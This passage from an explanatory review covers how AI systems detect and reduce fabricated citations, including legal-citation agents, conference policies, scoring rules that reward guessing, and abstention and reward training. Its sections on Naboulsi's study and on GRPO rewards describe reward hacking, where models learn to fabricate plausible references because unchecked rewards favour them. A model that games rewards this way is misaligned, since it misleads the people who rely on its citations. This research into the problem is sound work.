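| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

When run as an agent, GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web and read the decisions it found, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. This raised recall by 26 percentage points, but about six in ten flags were still wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised far fewer false flags but missed more errors. A judge's clerk with time to investigate might prefer GPT-5's results, while a court that wanted to question lawyers about suspicious citations would be better off with Claude Code's.

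About a quarter of the citations in the collection contain an error. The proportion is much lower in a typical brief, so both systems would have lower precision in a real court.

Every model except the smallest, Qwen3-8B, found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched case names. But many of the non-existent citations have implausible volume or page numbers, so more convincing ones could be harder to catch. The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false descriptions of a decision, but only 52.8% of the wrong pincites.

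Much of the trouble with pincites comes from paywalls. The page numbers in printed reporters come from commercial publishers, and for many decisions only Westlaw and LexisNexis provide them online. An agent with access only to free sources may find the right decision but be unable to tell which page a passage is on. Decisions missing from a database also cause false alarms, as in the earlier test on 132 correct citations that CourtListener lacked. Liu and colleagues needed Westlaw to verify their own data.

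Better access would not fix everything. The researchers examined the non-existent cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that GPT-5 missed. In 37% of these misses, the agent ran out of steps. In another 31%, it made a basic mistake, such as stopping before it had checked every citation. It repeated an identical citation lookup in 40% of the excerpts, often after the first had failed. Gaps in the free databases may have caused some of those failures.

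The excerpts had a median of two citations, so an agent that runs out of steps on a short passage would need many more steps for a whole brief.

### How conferences and arXiv act on flags

Some conferences now reject papers over hallucinated references. ICLR ran an automated checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations without full review. It also reported a significant number of false positives, according to Kim and colleagues. ACL also lists hallucinated references as grounds for rejection without full review. Badalova and Mayr note that when ACL checked the final versions of accepted papers in 2026, it found more than 100 that cited non-existent work. According to the headline of a *Nature* news article they also cite, arXiv would ban researchers who use hallucinated references.

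With penalties like these, a false alarm can do serious harm. Suppose a paper has 50 references, all genuine, and the cascade wrongly flags each one with a probability of 3.7%. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.963⁵⁰, or about 85%. A conference that rejected any paper with a flagged reference would therefore reject most papers by honest authors.

Human review prevents this, but it takes a lot of work. Kim and colleagues estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS receives about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each. At arXiv's rate of fabrication, the cascade would flag about 20,400 of those 500,000 references, and about 18,400 of the flags would be wrong. Xu and colleagues' 16 assistants took about a month to check 2,530 flags, so the same team would need about eight months to check 20,400.

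Organisers can reduce this work by sorting flags by the evidence behind them. If a database lists the title under different authors, a reviewer can compare the two entries in a minute. If no database has the work, the reviewer needs the longer search that Linardon and colleagues used. If only one database lacks a reference, Kim and colleagues recommend sending it to a person instead of flagging it. They also advise treating every flag as a reason to check the reference, because a flag is an accusation against a named author.

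Authors can do much of the checking more easily before they submit. In a paper with 50 genuine references, the cascade would wrongly flag about two, and the author should already have both sources.

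## Training models to cite accurately or to abstain

A verifier catches errors after a model has made them. Developers can also train a model to make fewer errors, either by recalling references more accurately or by saying when it doesn't know one. Ordinary training can encourage a model to guess, because many scoring systems never penalise wrong answers.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam. Most tests of these models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being correct scores *p* points on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than leaving a blank, even when *p* is tiny. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but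 possibly less than for a fair answer with false details.

Developers tune their models to do well on these tests, so the scores influence training even though they are not training rewards. The same arithmetic applies to any training reward that scores answers this way.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for mistakes and stating it in the test's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of a guess is then:

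p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a guess pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of a reference's five fields (authors, title, journal, year and DOI) right, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The table gives the expected scores for grading the reference as a whole and for grading each field separately.

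| Threshold *t* | Cost of a mistake | Whole reference (33% likely to be right) | One field (80% likely to be right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.34 | +0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.69 | +0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.72 | −1.00 |

Under ordinary scoring (*t* = 0), the model should write the whole reference, even though the reference will contain an error two times in three. At a threshold of 0.5 or 0.75, the model should withhold the reference if the grader marks it as a whole, but fill in every field if the grader marks each field separately. At a threshold of 0.9, it should leave every field blank.

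It isn't realistic to assume that errors in different fields are independent, because a model that has memorized a paper well tends to get several fields right together. If each of five fields is right 80% of the time, all five could be right in as many as 80% of references, if the errors always fall in the same references, or in none, if every reference has exactly one error.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

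The scoring argument explains why a model guesses, but not why it lacks the right answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, addressed that earlier question with a theorem about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ m − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *m* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *F* is the number of true facts and *H* the number of possible false ones. The term *c* measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies.

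If many facts appeared only once in the data, many others probably never appeared. A well-calibrated model gives unseen facts some probability, but it can't distinguish them from similar false statements. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model could not work out from a rule, and only when false versions greatly outnumber true ones. It also assumes that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others, and that the training data contains no errors and at most one such fact per document. The 2025 paper extends the result to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

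The result also applies only to calibrated models, and later training can change a model's calibration. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain.

Kalai and Vempala doubted that their theorem explains false references, because authors and institutions publicise their papers, so most titles appear several times in indexes, CVs and other papers. They saw "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", except perhaps for very new publications. They suggested limited model capacity as another cause, which fits Smith and colleagues' account of interference. The theorem may apply better to full author lists and page numbers, which most mentions of a paper shorten or leave out, but that is an inference.

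Later work has questioned how informative the bound is for real models. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without an extra assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, the bound is uninformative once the training data is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the strength of the relationship varied greatly with the type of model, its size and the data. The share of facts seen once is therefore a poor predictor of a particular model's error rate.

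### Fabrication at each stage of training

If scoring encourages guessing, false references should become more common after pretraining, when developers start to train a model on how to answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this on saved versions of three open models from four stages of training. Of the 900 questions on law, science and medicine, a third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

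On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers without any reward, so rewards can't be the whole explanation. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on obscure works, where models are most likely to guess, but it rose about as steeply on well-known ones.

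The pretrained models had low rates mainly because they rarely cited anything. The pretrained version of OLMo 2, for example, gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version.

Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in the models with further training. Asking for a longer answer, without mentioning sources, raised it only to 45%. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring program on surface features, such as the number of citations and their format. It scored the final model's answer higher than the pretrained model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs where both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counts citations without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more.

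Naboulsi concludes that rewards are a possible but unproven cause, because the study never changed a reward during training. The models may instead have learned to do what users ask. The absolute rates are also rough, since about a fifth of the citations that the study's AI judge labeled fabricated were real.

### Training a model to abstain

A prompt can make a model abstain more often without any training. When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 32% of answers included a citation, compared with about two-thirds with the other prompts.

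Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used short factual questions, not requests for references, to test whether open models follow the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increases the penalty for a wrong answer, changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

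Abstaining that often loses many useful answers. A model that abstains on 91% of questions can answer at most 9% correctly. When Moon told the same models never to abstain, they got 35% to 61% right.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow the rule at two thresholds, but the model didn't apply it consistently at others. It also stopped abstaining when Moon added one line to the prompt. A version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but still failed a test that Moon had set in advance. Moon also mentions a study by Che and colleagues in which reinforcement learning could lead a model to abstain every time.

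A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead, using the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Raising the threshold then never makes the model answer more often. But the estimate needs adjusting against questions with known answers, and the adjustment may not carry over to new material. After Moon adjusted it on one set of trivia questions and tested it on another at a threshold of 0.75, the method did worse than the simple "I abstain" line.

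*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) trained Llama 3 models to answer with citations and tested how often they refused when they had neither a relevant document nor the knowledge to answer. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 28.8% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 28.2%, compared with 24.7% and 22.0% for the best alternative methods. The trained models still answered about seven times in ten when they should have refused.

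*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention training generalises poorly across domains and that further fine-tuning can erode its effects. A model that learns to decline requests for medical papers it doesn't know might therefore still invent court cases.

A model that knows more isn't necessarily more cautious. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test in April 2026, the highest score at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, it got nearly 40% of all the questions wrong.

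None of these abstention experiments scored the fields of a reference separately. Chen and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in lists of 15 references still allow an estimate of the effect of withholding whole references. If training taught this model to withhold every reference with a wrong title and no others, 40 out of 100 references would remain. None of them would be wholly invented sources or non-existent works by real authors, but at least 27 would still have an error in the author list.

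A model that withheld every reference with any error would keep only 8 of the 100. Leaving the doubtful fields blank would preserve all 40 works that a reader could find, without the false names. These figures are calculated from one model's errors, and none of these experiments trained a model to leave individual fields blank. Niimi's test of GPT-4.1 showed that just allowing blanks isn't enough.

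### Rewarding references that a database confirms

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows two ways of scoring a hypothetical group of four references. In one, the program gives 1 point for any title that exists. In the other, it gives the point only if the authors match too.

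| Reference | Title only: reward | Title only: advantage | Title and authors: reward | Title and authors: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.0 | 1 | +1.7 |
| Real title, wrong authors | 1 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Real author, non-existent work | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Wholly invented source | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.6 |

A title-only reward encourages the reference with the wrong authors as strongly as the correct one. Checking the authors as well removes that encouragement.

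The closest published example is *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and authors' replies. The whole attempt receives a penalty of −1.0 if any reference fails to match the title and arXiv number of a paper that the model found with its search tool. This should discourage invented works and arXiv numbers taken from other papers. The matching rule doesn't mention authors, however, so a reference with the wrong authors would probably escape the penalty. A correct reference that the model remembered but didn't retrieve also incurs the penalty.

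*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find the right paper for a given passage. A 4-billion-parameter model searches for papers, reads some of the results and chooses one, and the reward depends only on that final choice. The model can choose only from papers it has retrieved through Semantic Scholar, so it can't invent a source even before training, and training can improve only its choice of paper. The reward treats the paper cited in the published text as the right answer, although another paper might support the passage equally well.

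The check can also be much narrower. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes models that cite numbered passages in their prompt. The largest penalty applies when a model cites a passage number that doesn't exist, such as passage 7 when it received only five, but not when it cites the wrong one of those five.

All three systems give the model documents to cite, so they don't test whether rewarding references that match a database would improve those the model writes from memory. The way such a reward works suggests two risks. Databases lack many genuine works, so it would penalize some correct references to regional journals or old reports. A model might also learn to cite a few famous papers that are sure to match, even when they have little to do with the request.

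### Tying knowledge to its source documents

Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to remember which document a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train models to do this. They generated 100,000 documents about fictitious people and gave each document an identifier made from the opening letters of the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

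The researchers inserted the identifiers into the documents and continued pretraining a model on them. They then trained the model to answer questions about some of the documents and name its source, and tested it on questions about the rest.

Training software often packs several documents into one sequence. At first, this led Khalifa and colleagues' model to connect one document's identifier with facts from another, an error similar to a false reference that borrows a real identifier. They fixed this by preventing the model from using one document while processing the next. They also had to train on extra copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. They report reasonable accuracy with little harm to the model's general ability to predict text. But each fact appeared in only one document, which makes the task simpler than citing real research.

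In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Wikipedia articles, web pages and arXiv papers, using titles as identifiers. When they only added the title to the end of each document, the model could often name the source of an exact quotation but not of a paraphrase. They then generated extra training text that restated the facts in different ways, including questions about what a named source contained and questions about which source supported a given fact.

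With two small Qwen models, this raised citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, by up to 30.2 percentage points over the simpler method. The results were still improving when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original collection. GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers than these models, but its citations were less reliable.

Huang and colleagues also restricted the model to titles in the collection, which rules out invented sources and non-existent works by real authors, although the model can still name the wrong document. The citations have no author field, so the study doesn't show whether this training would stop a model from giving real titles the wrong authors. As with retrieval, copying the authors from a stored record would be safer than letting the model write them.

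A model trained this way also needs more training before it can cite new papers, whereas a retrieval system only needs new records. Huang and colleagues got their best overall results by combining the two approaches. The model's own citations helped most when the search results were poor, and retrieved citations did better when the search worked well.
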